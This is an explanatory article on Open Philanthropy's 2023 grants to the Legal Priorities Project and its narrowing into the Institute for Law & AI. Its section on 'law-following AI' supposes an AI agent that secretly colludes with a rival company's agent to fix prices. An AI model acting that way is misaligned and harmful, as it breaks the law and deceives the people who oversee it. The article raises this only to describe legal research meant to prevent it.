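# Open Philanthropy's grants to the Legal Priorities Project, now the Institute for Law & AI

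## The funder, the legal nonprofit and the three grants

Researchers from Harvard University set up the Legal Priorities Project (LPP), a small nonprofit, to find out which problems legal scholars should work on, and then to work on them. It now deals only with artificial intelligence and is called the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI). In 2023, before LPP changed its name, the American grantmaker Open Philanthropy recommended three grants to it, totaling $279,000.

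| Date | Amount | Purpose | Filed under |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2023 | $34,000 | Research on high-impact litigation in South Asia | Potential risks from advanced AI; biosecurity and pandemic preparedness; farm animal welfare |
| June 2023 | $170,000 | General support | Global catastrophic risks |
| August 2023 | $75,000 | Summer Research Fellowship in Law & AI | Potential risks from advanced AI |

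The LPP grants were tiny by Open Philanthropy's standards. Its chief executive, Alexander Berger, wrote in *Our Progress in 2022 and Plans For 2023* that it expected to recommend over $700 million in 2023. The grants come to about 0.04% of that.

### How Open Philanthropy makes a grant

Open Philanthropy's staff find and investigate things to fund, but legally they only "recommend" grants, because the money belongs to other people. Most of it comes from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a married couple whose fortune comes from Facebook, which Moskovitz co-founded. According to Open Philanthropy's *Governance*, the couple account for most of its grantmaking and also cover its running costs. Their foundation, Good Ventures, has no full-time staff and relies on outside recommendations. It paid for $575 million of grants that Open Philanthropy recommended in 2023.

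Other grants go through a donor-advised fund, a charitable account whose sponsor holds the money and pays it out on the donor's advice. The sponsor makes the final decision, but Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, tells its grantees in *Frequently Asked Questions (Institutions)* that over 99% of recommended grants are eventually approved.

The LPP money seems to have been paid through both routes. Grantable's *Legal Priorities Inc*, a funding profile compiled by a software company from US tax filings, lists $75,000 from the Good Ventures Foundation for the summer fellowship under 2024. It also lists $34,000 from the National Philanthropic Trust in 2023. That trust houses one of the grantmaker's donor-advised funds, so this is very probably the litigation grant, although the match rests on the amount and the year (the filing gives the purpose only as "human services"). The profile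 lists no separate payment of $170,000. Good Ventures' *Grants Database* also includes the $34,000 grant, so an entry there is not reliable proof of who made the payment.

The route makes some difference to the recipient. To remain a public charity, a US charity has to show that enough of its income counts as public support. Coefficient Giving tells its grantees that money from the donor-advised funds counts and money from the Good Ventures Foundation does not.

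*Our Grantmaking So Far*, by Helen Toner, describes how Open Philanthropy recommended grants in its early years, when Toner managed the process. A grant investigator, usually the program officer for the field, first worked out roughly why to make the grant, how much to give, what the money would buy, who else might fund it and what could go wrong. If the idea still looked good, the investigator asked colleagues for permission to express "strong interest", so that the applicant would not spend weeks on a proposal with no chance. The two sides then settled the details, and senior staff signed off. Larger grants got more investigation.

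Senior staff need not be convinced by every grant, however. In a March 2017 update, Toner described a "50/40/10 rule". Senior staff should understand and agree with the case for at least half of an officer's grantmaking. For up to another 40%, they need only be able to easily imagine agreeing if they knew more. The officer can decide the last 10% after basic checks for risk to Open Philanthropy itself. It is unclear whether the rule still applied in 2023, but some delegation of this kind is hard to avoid when giving several hundred million dollars a year. A $34,000 grant may therefore reflect what one well-informed person thought worth trying, and it would be a mistake to treat it as institutional doctrine.

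Open Philanthropy also filed each grant under a focus area, which its database at the time listed along with the recipient, amount and date. It chose focus areas by asking how important, neglected and tractable a problem was (tractable meaning how far extra work would help), then assigned each area to staff who knew the field. A grant's focus area therefore suggests which staff judged it and what they hoped it would achieve. The litigation grant is filed under three focus areas, one of which, farm animal welfare, has little to do with the other two.

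Open Philanthropy became Coefficient Giving on 18 November 2025. *The Story Behind Our New Name* (Coefficient Giving 2025) says that for most of its history it had worked mainly as "outsourced staff for Good Ventures", and outsiders took the two for the same organisation. That description no longer fitted by 2025. According to its press release (Coefficient Giving 2025), more than $100 million came from other donors in 2024, and more than twice as much in 2025 before the announcement. The old name also suggested an unusual openness, dating from a time when staff published notes of nearly every conversation with an expert, but they had long since stopped doing so as the organisation grew. When the name changed, the old programs became funds that other donors can join. Each fund now shows its own selection of featured grants in place of the former central database, so a three-year-old grant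 of $34,000 can be harder to find. Open Philanthropy remains the correct name for the funder when discussing the grants of 2023.

### General support and project grants

The $170,000 grant was general support, which the recipient may spend on any of its work, including salaries, rent and projects conceived after the money arrived. The other two were project grants, each restricted to one stated piece of work. Under Coefficient Giving's current terms, grantees must return any money left at the end of a restricted grant or ask for more time, but general support has no such requirement.

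The two kinds of grant are evidence of different things. General support backs an organisation as a whole. Toner described one type of grant that Open Philanthropy found especially attractive, which goes to people who seem very competent or share the funder's values, and who have a reasonable idea but too little money. If the people are strong enough, Toner wrote, the funder need not worry much about the idea, which is mostly evidence that they could use more funds. An unrestricted grant to LPP fits that description, and suggests that somebody at Open Philanthropy trusted LPP's judgement and liked its general direction, which Open Philanthropy summed up as legal research on risks from AI and biosecurity threats. The grant doesn't show which of LPP's projects Open Philanthropy cared about, or whether it cared equally about both risks.

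A project grant is more exact evidence of a funder's views, but it covers less of the grantee's work. Open Philanthropy's $75,000 grant shows that it wanted more people trained in law and AI risk and thought LPP could train them, but not what it thought of LPP's other work. According to its call for applications, LPP offered fellows $10,000 each for 8 to 12 weeks of research in the summer of 2023 on how law could reduce existential risks from AI. At that rate, $75,000 would pay for seven fellows, with $5,000 left over.

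If LPP would have held the fellowship anyway, the grant freed $75,000 for other uses and worked much like general support. The dates are consistent with this but don't prove it. Applications for the 2023 fellowship closed on 6 July and the grant is dated August, so LPP had publicly committed to the fellowship before the award. But Open Philanthropy staff could have expressed "strong interest" well before then, and LPP might have relied on that when planning. Open Philanthropy's investigators were supposed to ask whether a grantee could find the money elsewhere, but their answer in this case is not public.

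We may learn even less about LPP from the litigation grant. LPP's annual report for 2022 listed Kaustubh Chaturvedi among former staff and programme participants who had gone on to other work, as an "Open Philanthropy grantee researching impact litigation strategies in South and Southeast Asia". The $34,000 grant was for nearly the same subject. Perhaps it paid for Chaturvedi's research and LPP mainly gave that research an institutional home, though this is a guess based on the similar subjects. If so, Open Philanthropy was funding a particular person and question, and the grant was only loosely connected to LPP's own agenda.

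### What "legal priorities research" means

LPP's founders started from longtermism, the view that protecting the long-term future, including people not yet born, is a key moral priority. This view gives a strong reason to worry about existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of another permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. If future people count morally, and there could be very many of them, then an event that prevents them from ever living is among the worst that could happen.

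Longtermism and concern about extinction don't always go together. Someone with no interest in the distant future can still want to prevent extinction, since it would kill everyone now alive, and a longtermist can work on things that have little to do with extinction, such as constitutional rights for future generations. LPP did both kinds of work and later had to choose between them.

"Legal priorities research" was the Legal Priorities Project's own term. LPP explained at its launch that the meta-level work is to determine which problems legal scholars should work on, and the object-level work is to do legal research on those problems. Its early website, which the legal research blog beSpacific quoted at length, gave the meta-level work as the primary goal.

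In the comments under the launch announcement, a reader asked why nuclear war was not on the list. LPP replied that it was considering nuclear security but had to be selective, and was looking for areas that were relevant, neglected and tractable. It added that nuclear security might be less neglected than the others. Open Philanthropy applied this test, nearly word for word, to its own focus areas. Because funder and grantee shared a method before any money passed between them, their similar priorities are weak evidence that either one influenced the other.

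One object-level example is an argument about criminal law that Christoph Winter, LPP's founder and director, made in a podcast interview, Hear This Idea's *Christoph Winter on the Legal Priorities Project* (2021). If someone sets fire to a house without knowing that a person is inside, and the person escapes unhurt, the law may add to the punishment because the fire put a particular life in danger. If the house was empty, nobody was in danger, but the arsonist may still be punishable for taking the risk of endangering somebody. Winter suggested that the same reasoning might apply to a developer who builds a very powerful AI system without making sure that it will not go horribly wrong, even if nobody can yet say what the danger is or whom it threatens. He put this forward only as a possibility, and a court might not accept it, but asking what existing law already forbids is ordinary legal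 work.

Winter also held that legal scholars should choose their questions deliberately and be open about their assumptions whether or not they accept longtermism, and that someone with other values could do so and arrive at a different list. This is logically right, but the project's own list depends largely on longtermism, since a scholar who gives no special weight to future people would be unlikely to begin with AI and engineered pathogens. At the launch, the founders presented their choice of areas as a consequence of longtermism.

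They also examined whether other lawyers shared the assumption. Winter and Eric Martínez, another of the founders, asked legal academics how much the law protects people at various distances in the future, and how much it should. For people living more than 100 years from now, respondents rated current protection at roughly a third of what it should be. The gap was wider than for any other group in the survey, including non-human animals and people outside the country. Winter noted, as a reason for caution, that the same academics rated environmental law as better able to protect future generations than law as a whole, which is inconsistent because law as a whole includes environmental law.

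The interview also helps explain why anyone would connect LPP with litigation in South Asia. Winter observed that future people cannot vote and that most others who cared about the long term were already addressing legislators. Winter suggested that courts might be a better place to try, since in liberal democracies they protect groups that lose out in elections, but called this an ongoing question. By the end of 2022, LPP had an internal report on litigation for the long term, which a researcher had begun as a summer fellow the year before.

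### How LPP began

Sources date LPP's beginning to 2018, 2019 or 2020 because they refer to different events. The idea came out of Harvard Law School's effective altruism group in the autumn of 2018. (Effective altruism is a movement whose members try to use evidence and reasoning to do the most good with their money and careers.) The organisation dates from 2019. LawAI's *Practical legal analysis for AI policy* says Winter and Martínez met and launched the project at Harvard Law School that year, and LPP's annual report for 2022 dates its "inception" to late 2019. The public launch followed in 2020. *Legal Priorities Project*, a wiki entry on the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site, gives 2020 as the founding year and dates the announcement to 30 August.

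The announcement named four founding members. Winter, who led the project, taught law at ITAM, a university in Mexico City, and was also at Harvard. Cullen O'Keefe worked at the AI company OpenAI and was affiliated with the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, so the project had at least one link to AI from the start. Martínez was at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and Jonas Schuett, who now goes by Jonas Freund, was at Goethe University Frankfurt. But LawAI now describes Winter and Martínez as having launched LPP with help from the other two. By the end of 2022, two of the five board members, O'Keefe and Jade Leung, worked at OpenAI.

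LPP's first funding came from Ben Delo, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency exchange BitMEX, rather than from Open Philanthropy. He gave two rounds before the launch, on the advice of Effective Giving, an organisation that helps wealthy donors choose where to give. LPP used the money to assemble a team, register as a tax-exempt charity, teach a seminar at Harvard Law School and run its first summer fellowship. The founders were also considering a permanent centre at a leading American or British law school within two years.

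The Legal Priorities Project began with four areas of work: the governance of advanced AI, risks from synthetic biology, extreme risks from climate change, and institutional design and decision-making. Its full research agenda was due in December 2020 but came out in January 2021. By then, climate change was no longer a main area.

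## How the research agenda narrowed to AI law

LPP narrowed its work in two steps. In the 2021 interview with Hear This Idea, Winter distinguished laws that protect future generations in general, such as a constitutional clause, from laws that guard against a particular danger, such as an engineered pandemic. LPP began by working on both, then moved away from general protection towards particular dangers, and later dropped every danger except AI. An argument for focusing on particular dangers may not support focusing on AI alone.

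### The agenda of January 2021

Winter, Schuett and colleagues published the research agenda on 6 January 2021. Its main areas were AI, synthetic biology, institutional design and "meta-research", or research on how legal scholars should choose their questions. The agenda ended with space governance and animal law, which also met LPP's criteria but which LPP had not yet compared closely with the other areas. Climate change had no chapter, although Condon, Winter and Schuett treat climate law as a priority area in an undated discussion paper. LPP was still expanding the agenda shortly before narrowing it, and listed a new chapter on extreme climate change among its work for 2022.

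Much of the agenda consists of questions that a legal scholar could take up. The National Academies' *Charting a Responsible Future in AI and Biosecurity* (2023), a briefing packet for a webinar, reprints the chapters on AI and biology. These are typical questions from LPP's areas at the time:

- **AI:** Does criminal law already punish people who raise the risk of an AI catastrophe? The authors suggested looking at section 221 of the German Criminal Code, which covers abandoning a person to serious danger.
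- **Synthetic biology:** Which criminal and civil laws deter people from using a biological weapon, and how could lawmakers adapt them now that more people can get hold of the tools?
- **Institutional design:** How could a democracy represent people who are not yet born? One of LPP's summer fellows worked on this for the United States in 2021.
- **Meta-research:** Should legal scholars concentrate on international, comparative or national law?
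- **Animal law:** Would gradual or fundamental legal change do more good for animals? The authors were very unsure, and expected the best approach to mix the two.

AI already came first in this agenda. It cited the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates that, within a century, AI has a 10% chance of causing an existential catastrophe and engineered pandemics have about a 3% chance, but it warned readers not to rely on the exact numbers. It also noted "surprisingly little legal research" on AI's long-term effects. Its view of AI law was broader than LawAI's is now, and included how to share the wealth that AI might create and when the law should protect artificial minds that can suffer.

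LPP thought the period after COVID-19 could be a particularly good time for research on biological risk, because governments might briefly be willing to change the law. Two years later, it made much the same argument about AI.

### The five reasons of 2023

LPP explained its change of direction in its annual report for 2022. It published the report on 2 May 2023, five months after ChatGPT came out, so the reasons include events of early 2023. The Legal Priorities Project gave five:

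- Transformative AI, meaning AI that changes society about as much as the industrial revolution did, now seemed likely to arrive much sooner.
- Since ChatGPT and GPT-4, legal scholars and policymakers had become readier to take AI seriously.
- Researchers increasingly agreed on what would reduce the risk, such as testing models for dangerous abilities and regulating the computing power used to build them.
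- Policymakers and legal scholars had grown wary of openly longtermist work since the collapse of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose founder was a prominent longtermist donor.
- LPP had already done a lot to show that legal protection for future generations was common sense, and expected further work on this to bring less and less.

Only the first three reasons concern AI. The other two are reasons to stop arguing for future generations in general, but an organisation with only those two reasons could have turned to pandemics instead.

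Short AI timelines greatly weaken the case for LPP's older work. If transformative AI is ten years away, a constitutional principle that courts need thirty years to develop would come too late to affect it. In 2021, Winter defended broad constitutional norms partly because courts could extend them as people came to care about more distant others, while granting that more precise norms might be better in the near term.

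Short timelines for advanced AI are also a problem for work on AI law, because statutes and law journals are slow. LPP responded by writing more reports and primers, which it could deliver faster and tailor to decision-makers. The premise that advanced AI may arrive soon therefore supports quick, practical legal work on AI much better than academic work on it. LPP offered little evidence for this premise at the time, beyond a mention of recent breakthroughs and one citation, but AI has advanced so fast since then that the premise looks far more plausible today.

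LPP admitted in a footnote that two and a half years earlier, roughly when it was finishing the agenda, it had not anticipated this focus on short timelines. So largely the same people had applied their method in 2021 and produced a much broader list. A good part of what changed in between was a forecast, and if that forecast had been wrong, the case for narrowing would have been much weaker.

LPP thought the new interest in AI could lead officials to take seriously the risk of misalignment, in which AI systems pursue goals their makers did not intend. That would create openings for good regulation. But officials might also see only that AI was powerful and pass rules that ignored the risk, and lawyers would then be needed to keep bad rules from becoming permanent. This reasoning is a little too convenient, since both outcomes call for more work on AI. A better version of the argument is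 that governments were about to write rules for AI, and early rules are hard to undo.

The publicity after ChatGPT should have counted somewhat against focusing on AI under the neglectedness test that LPP had applied to nuclear security in 2020. LPP did not discuss this, but it could fairly have answered that newspaper coverage does not replace legal research, and that demand for such research was probably growing faster than the number of people able to do it.

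The reason that has the most to do with lawyers is agreement on what would help. Once researchers agree that AI companies should test their models before release, lawyers have to work out whether a US agency can order the tests under existing law and whether a court would strike the order down. LPP's work on biology had not reached that point. Laurens Prins, its head of legal strategies, had surveyed experts on which legal measures against biological risk were most promising, but was still writing up the results.

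Agreement within a small field can also come from shared assumptions, and LPP was not a detached observer of this field. Besides the two board members from OpenAI, a third worked at the Centre for the Governance of AI. These ties don't make the agreement wrong.

**The reception of longtermism.** The fourth reason is about LPP's audience. The failure of a cryptocurrency exchange doesn't change how much future people matter, but an organisation that hopes to influence judges and officials can legitimately consider its audience. It is hard to tell how much the mood had changed, because LPP gave no survey or example.

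**Diminishing returns.** LPP could point to accepted papers, surveys, and its contribution to the Maastricht Principles on the Human Rights of Future Generations, a document that gathers states' existing obligations. This is decent evidence that LPP had made its case to scholars, but much weaker evidence that anybody had gained any protection. In the 2021 interview, Winter said that 81 constitutions already protected future generations, but that Nigeria and South Sudan had never created the funds for them that their constitutions provided for.

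LPP claimed only that it expected diminishing returns in "research insights and reputational gains". This is plausible, since another survey of law professors would probably teach little. The gap between constitutional text and practice remained, but LPP chose not to prioritize it.

Two further considerations supported narrowing the agenda, though LPP did not list them among its reasons. One is what LPP called the "Most Important Case Hypothesis": most of a law's effect on the world may come from how well it handles a few extremely important cases, regardless of how it does on average. For example, a safety rule might be a minor nuisance to a thousand AI companies but prevent a disaster at one of them. The rule would do badly in the typical case, but its total effect might make it one of the best laws on the books. If many laws are like this, legal research should concentrate on a few extreme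 scenarios. LPP offered the hypothesis tentatively and acknowledged that it might not hold. LPP also needed its other premises to argue that the extreme scenarios involve AI.

LPP was also small, with the equivalent of 3.6 full-time researchers in 2022. That year it advertised four senior research posts, received 79 applications and hired one person, Matthijs Maas, who works on AI. A team that small could hardly be expert in AI, biology, climate and outer space at once. This may be the best practical argument for specialising, and it would have applied in 2021 too.

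### What LPP changed and what it kept

LPP announced that it would shift more of its work to existential risk, more of that work to AI, and more of its AI work to near-term legal questions facing companies and regulators. It also planned to spend more time on US law, reasoning that if transformative AI came soon, an American company would probably build it. Its examples included Section 230, which shields online platforms from liability for what their users post, and the First Amendment, which could block some AI rules if courts treat a model's output as speech. Another was the major questions doctrine, under which US courts require clear permission from Congress before an agency decides a matter of great economic or political importance. An agency that tried to license AI models under an old, vaguely worded statute could lose in court on that ground alone.

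LPP would produce fewer studies of the kind that had introduced longtermism to legal academics, and it would start no major new projects on general protection for future generations, though it could return to that subject if a good opportunity came up.

LPP's plans did not commit it to working only on AI, and much of its broader work continued. Prins was completing the internal report on biological risk, which covered ten intermediate objectives and how experts in science, public health, law and grantmaking had ranked them. Another project gave real judges the same cases about catastrophic risk under different laws, to see which laws worked best. The cases covered pandemics and climate change as well as AI. Villalobos, Maas and Winter were writing a paper arguing that international law already obliges states to reduce existential risk.

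The plans caused no public argument on the EA Forum. The annual report has two comments there, one from a reader praising it and one from LPP thanking the reader. The closest thing to a published objection is in LPP's own agenda, which had called the separation between animal law and longtermism "a mistake, in both directions", because very few people worked on the two together. The five reasons given in 2023 don't address that point directly. LPP could reply only that AI had become more urgent, which may well be true, but the combination would still be neglected.

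Another objection is that AI and biology are hard to separate. The National Academies held their webinar in November 2023 because AI tools had begun to design new proteins, and they gave participants LPP's chapters on both subjects to read. A group that drops biology could lose the expertise to deal with such tools. But a law about AI models that help design pathogens is still an AI law, so a specialist in AI law can work on it with biologists' help.

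### From more AI to only AI

LPP finished narrowing its agenda to AI law between May 2023 and February 2024. In the annual report, it planned a summer research fellowship for people already familiar with longtermism. But the fellowship it advertised that summer was in "Law & AI", and Open Philanthropy recommended a grant for it in August. By 7 February 2024, LPP had been renamed LawAI and was inviting applications for the next fellowship, with a deadline of 16 February. It suggested nine topics, including liability and the design of an international organisation, and wanted all the research to address risks from transformative AI.

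LPP changed its name between late November 2023 and early February 2024. In the EA Forum's list of posts under *Institute for Law and AI*, an announcement of three new reports on 28 November still linked to LPP's old website, and the first post under the new name is the fellowship notice of 7 February. The suggested citation in *Advanced AI governance* (Maas, 2023) lists the Institute for Law & AI as publisher and November 2023 as the date, but somebody probably updated it later, because LPP announced the report as its own that month.

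LawAI now explains more briefly why it works only on AI. It says that after exploring problems "ranging from pandemic preparedness to institutional design", it became convinced that AI was the most important legal challenge of the time and saw a clear gap in rigorous legal research on the subject. The organization had made similar points about AI in its January 2021 agenda but kept several other areas, so these points don't explain the timing by themselves. The reasons from 2023, above all the shorter timelines, are also needed to explain it.

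The current explanation doesn't mention longtermism or its troubles after FTX. If LPP was right that longtermism put officials off, a think tank that advises officials would have good reason not to mention it, so the omission reveals little about how much FTX mattered to the decision. The omission may also have an ordinary reason, since "about" pages are short. In 2023 LPP's stated mission was to reduce existential risk and help future generations flourish, whereas LawAI's is to promote "security, welfare, and the rule of law".

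Neither explanation quite justifies giving up everything else. The 2023 reasons support giving AI a greater share of the agenda, and a top priority leaves room for a second one. The advantage of being known for one thing, both to applicants and to officials who might call for advice, is probably the deciding factor, but this is a guess.

### LawAI's work in 2025 and 2026

LawAI has three research teams, and their 2025 work follows the 2023 plans fairly closely. The US team advises legislatures and studies what existing law allows. In June 2025, Congress was considering a moratorium on state AI laws in a large budget bill. According to LawAI's *Annual Report 2025*, the team argued that the moratorium raised serious problems under the Byrd Rule, which keeps provisions with little to do with the budget out of bills the Senate can pass by a simple majority. The team briefed congressional staff,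 and the Senate later voted to remove the moratorium, though it is hard to say how much LawAI's analysis contributed.

The institute planned to concentrate on the United States, but it also has an EU team, partly because the EU's AI Act, which came into force in August 2024, applies to American companies that sell in Europe. Winter advised the European AI Office on the safety and security chapter of its code of practice for general-purpose AI. The code was published in July 2025, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed it. In early 2026 the team and the University of Cambridge began publishing a detailed legal commentary on the parts of the Act that cover general-purpose models.

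The third team, Legal Frontiers, works on problems that LawAI expects more capable AI to bring. Its main idea is "law-following AI", which O'Keefe, Winter and two co-authors set out in the *Fordham Law Review*. For example, a company might tell an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks by itself, to win as many contracts as possible, and the agent might work out that the surest way is to secretly fix prices with a rival's agent. Lawmakers could make the company pay afterwards, and LawAI's US team studies that kind of liability. Law-following AI is meant to prevent the price-fixing by requiring designers to build agents that refuse to break the law, whatever their owners want.

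Winter recommended this to the European Parliament in July 2025. He argued that laws come from a democratic process, unlike the values a company picks for its product, and that agents could adjust when a parliament changes the law. Without such limits, he warned, "we risk creating AI agents that blindly follow orders". That danger is greatest when the person giving the orders has little to fear from a court, for instance because they control the police.

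The idea has roots in LPP's 2021 research agenda. In it, LPP asked how far the law could serve as a stand-in for desirable values in an AI system, and warned that existing law could become very hard to change if AI systems took over much of the work of courts. A similar problem applies to agents that obey every law, since they would obey bad laws too, and Winter's argument from democracy does not help in a dictatorship. Lawyers also often disagree about whether something is illegal. An agent that refused every doubtful task would be close to useless, but one that gave itself the benefit of the doubt might not be following the law. LawAI treats questions like these as open, and held a workshop on them in August 2025.

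Later work took the idea in two directions. In December 2025 Maas and Tobi Olasunkanmi proposed AI agents that follow treaties, which could make a state's promises more credible because its own AI systems would refuse to break them. Henry Thompson, an economist who was a LawAI summer fellow, argued from a simple model that budgets and government penalties can lead even an agent with alien goals to behave normally. If Thompson is right, good institutions can do some of what people usually expect technical alignment to do.

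In 2026, LawAI plans to emphasise "radical optionality", meaning policies that keep a government's choices open while nobody knows how AI will develop. One example is its report on how the US government could quickly bring in technical experts during an AI-related security crisis, an ability that would be useful under almost any forecast. LPP had the equivalent of 6.7 full-time staff at the start of 2023. LawAI grew from 20 people to 28 during 2025 and expected to grow by about half in 2026, with hires including a director for new work on how governments could use AI to automate some of their own tasks.

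## What the grant pages say and leave out

Open Philanthropy's public pages on the three grants total seven sentences, or about 130 words. They are too short to be read as the funder's account of LPP's change of direction, and most of their wording depends on what each grant was for. LPP explained the change at much greater length in its report of 2 May 2023, after the February grant and before the other two.

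### The three pages

The February page is a single sentence. Open Philanthropy described the $34,000 as support for research on "high-impact litigation in South Asia", and gave animal rights, pandemic prevention and AI safety as examples of causes such litigation could advance. High-impact litigation means lawsuits brought mainly for their effect beyond the parties, usually by setting a precedent.

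Open Philanthropy did not explain why it chose South Asia. One likely reason is that Indian courts accept "public interest" suits from people who have suffered no harm themselves, which helps when the victims cannot sue, as with animals or people not yet born. In 2014 India's Supreme Court banned jallikattu, a bull-taming sport, after the country's Animal Welfare Board went to court. (In 2023 it upheld state laws that allow the sport again, so even a famous victory may not last.)

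Good Ventures repeated the sentence in its own entry for the grant. In a separate line for the purpose, it wrote only that the money was for research on opportunities for high-impact litigation.

In the June page's three sentences, Open Philanthropy stated that the $170,000 was for general support, described LPP's work as strategic legal research to reduce existential risks from AI and biosecurity threats, and placed the grant within its "work on global catastrophic risks". That umbrella term covered several programs, including AI and biosecurity, so it suited a grantee that worked on both. The funder, now called Coefficient Giving, still needs a place for such grantees. Its *Global Catastrophic Risks Opportunities* describes a fund for work outside its dedicated AI and biosecurity funds.

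On the August page, also three sentences long, Open Philanthropy wrote that fellows would work with LPP's researchers on projects about law and the risks of advanced AI. This fits LPP's report for 2022, in which it planned to take only five to ten fellows and, unlike in earlier years, have them work mainly on topics chosen by its staff and partner organisations. Open Philanthropy placed this grant in its focus area of potential risks from advanced AI and did not mention biology.

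### Whether the pages record a shift

In date order, the grant pages cover three causes, then two, then one. A reader who knows that LPP became an institute for AI law could easily take this as a record of LPP narrowing its focus.

Only the June page describes LPP as an organisation. The February page describes a piece of research, and the August page describes a fellowship. A page about a "Law & AI" fellowship would focus on AI whatever Open Philanthropy thought of LPP's work on biology. The pages therefore give only one description of LPP's agenda, which isn't enough to show a trend.

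The June description also shows little sign of a turn to AI. Open Philanthropy made the award a month after LPP had announced that AI would take up more of its work, yet it mentioned AI and biosecurity side by side without indicating that either mattered more. This was probably accurate, since LPP still had research on biological risk under way, and its report described time spent on studies to guide its priorities in "artificial intelligence and biosecurity in particular". Open Philanthropy's staff may simply have used LPP's own terms.

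The dates are less informative than they look. According to LPP, its shift towards AI started in 2022, before any of the three awards. LPP also offered major donors a private version of its report with confidential updates, so Open Philanthropy may have known about the plans before the public did. But an award in June can follow months of investigation, and staff could have settled the main points before LPP's announcement. The wording of a grant page could also be later than the award, since Open Philanthropy's *Our process for publishing grant pages* says that staff drafted a page only after approving the grant and sometimes had a backlog.

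Still, $245,000 of the $279,000 came after the announcement. That is some evidence that the new direction did not deter Open Philanthropy, and the August grant shows that it was willing to fund part of it. It isn't evidence that Open Philanthropy asked for the change. Open Philanthropy did not mention a change in LPP's agenda on any of the pages.

The public record doesn't include two general support grants made a few years apart with different descriptions of LPP, or a letter turning down a proposal on biology. Either would be much better evidence of how the funder's view developed.

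### The litigation grant and Kaustubh Chaturvedi

The February grant is the hardest to reconcile with a narrowing focus, because LPP had already begun to move towards AI when Open Philanthropy recommended money for research that might help farm animals. This would make sense if the project was never really LPP's.

The evidence for this is that LPP's report for 2022 describes Kaustubh Chaturvedi as an Open Philanthropy grantee working on nearly the same subject. The same sentence describes another researcher, Taís Fernanda Blaúth, as an "LPP grantee". One would expect this distinction if Open Philanthropy had picked Chaturvedi and LPP had only received the money and hosted the work.

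Tax law makes such an arrangement more plausible. The $34,000 very probably came from a donor-advised fund, and US law taxes payments from such funds to individuals. A researcher would therefore need an organisation to accept the grant, and LPP would have been an obvious candidate because it already knew Chaturvedi and was interested in litigation.

However, no source confirms that the two grants were the same. Chaturvedi's research also covered Southeast Asia, and LPP listed Chaturvedi among people who had gone on to other things. Open Philanthropy may have supported Chaturvedi through a separate personal grant. Such a grant would be hard to trace because in 2023 Open Philanthropy stopped naming individual recipients on most of its grant pages and removed some names from older ones.

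Open Philanthropy did sometimes name a researcher when an institution received the money. When it granted $19,783 to the Touro College & University System, it stated that the money was for Professor Gabriel Weil's legal research on AI governance. The absence of Chaturvedi's name from the February page therefore counts against the hosting explanation, but only slightly, because a professor with a public post has less need for privacy than a researcher looking for governments or companies to sue.

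LPP could also have wanted the research for itself. José Villalobos had finished its internal report on long-term litigation, and Laurens Prins had spoken at its 2022 summer institute about a litigation strategy to limit catastrophic biological risk. Animal law had a small place in its research agenda. LPP was familiar with all three causes on the February page, but it is hard to see why an organisation with fewer than four full-time researchers, which was turning towards AI and American law, would start a project on South Asian courts.

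Hosting remains the most likely explanation. If it is right, the causes on the page were those of one researcher and the Open Philanthropy staff who liked the idea, and they are not evidence of LPP's agenda in early 2023. Otherwise, LPP was still taking on broad new work in February, which would suggest the narrowing was slower and less consistent than the May report implied.

### What Open Philanthropy publishes about its grants

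The three pages omit nearly everything that an outsider would need to judge the grants:

- why Open Philanthropy chose LPP, and what doubts it had
- who investigated the grant
- what LPP was supposed to achieve, and by when
- whether anybody checked afterwards, and what they found.

The missing dates matter most for LPP's $170,000 in general support. Open Philanthropy stated the term of some other grants, such as $500,000 "over two years" to FABRIC, but not of this one. The money may have been meant to last six months or two years, which would imply quite different levels of commitment.

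According to its *Why we don't write in detail about every grant*, Open Philanthropy generally published an in-depth account of most grants until September 2016, and liked to include both its hopes and its reservations. It occasionally wrote very little, either to save time or because a grantee was uncomfortable with what Open Philanthropy wanted to share.

Short grant pages became normal after *Update on How We're Thinking About Openness and Information Sharing* (Karnofsky, 2016) announced that Open Philanthropy had stopped writing in detail about every grant. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder who then led the organisation, gave several reasons. Full explanations had come to take a great deal of time. He had spent more than 70 hours, on top of other people's time, on two blog posts about why AI risk was a good cause for a philanthropist, and they were still only a broad outline. General readers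 seldom offered useful criticism because they could not see the whole case, so staff relied on specialists for that. In political work, a detailed page could also help opponents plan against the grantee.

Program officers used to write one document to recommend a grant internally and explain it to the public. By 2016 they wrote only the internal one, and other staff wrote a separate public version, which added to the work of publishing.

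Open Philanthropy therefore probably recorded its reasons for funding LPP in a document that outsiders cannot read, so the brevity of the grant pages doesn't show that its reasoning was thin. The communications team drafted each page, the investigator approved it, and the grantee sometimes saw it before publication, which is also a good reason not to read much into the wording. Whether a page uses "AI safety" or "risks from advanced AI" may depend only on who was drafting that week.

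For grants without a long write-up, Karnofsky promised the date, the amount, the recipient and a link to the focus area, so that readers could see what broader goals the grant served. The LPP pages meet this standard. The link explains the August grant adequately, since readers can see why Open Philanthropy would fund a fellowship in AI law from its general case for working on AI risk. The February grant is much harder to understand, because readers would have to consult three general cases and guess which of them had persuaded the grantmakers.

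Open Philanthropy's process called for the communications team to describe both the grant and "why we made it". Few people would want a funder to spend days explaining a $34,000 grant, but one more sentence would have taken almost no time. Just naming the researcher, with their permission, would have settled the question about Chaturvedi.

### Other grants for law and AI

Open Philanthropy disclosed a little more about an earlier grant to the law school of the University of California, Los Angeles. In May 2017 it recommended $1,536,222 for the school, more than five times what it later recommended for LPP. Open Philanthropy's *UCLA School of Law* names Helen Toner as the grant investigator and the law professors Edward Parson and Richard Re as leaders of the work. Parson and Re planned to hire two fellows for three years to do research, publish papers and hold meetings on the governance of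 advanced AI. Open Philanthropy also disclosed that Toner and UCLA staff had reviewed the page, and that Toner had not written it.

With the details on the UCLA page, an outsider could have checked in 2020 whether UCLA had hired two fellows and what they had published. Outsiders can't hold LPP to a plan for the $170,000, because the public never saw one. This is partly because general support has no fixed project to describe. But the UCLA page gives no more reasoning than the LPP pages. Open Philanthropy did not explain why it chose UCLA over another law school or what it hoped the fellows would find out, even though it was spending over $1.5 million.

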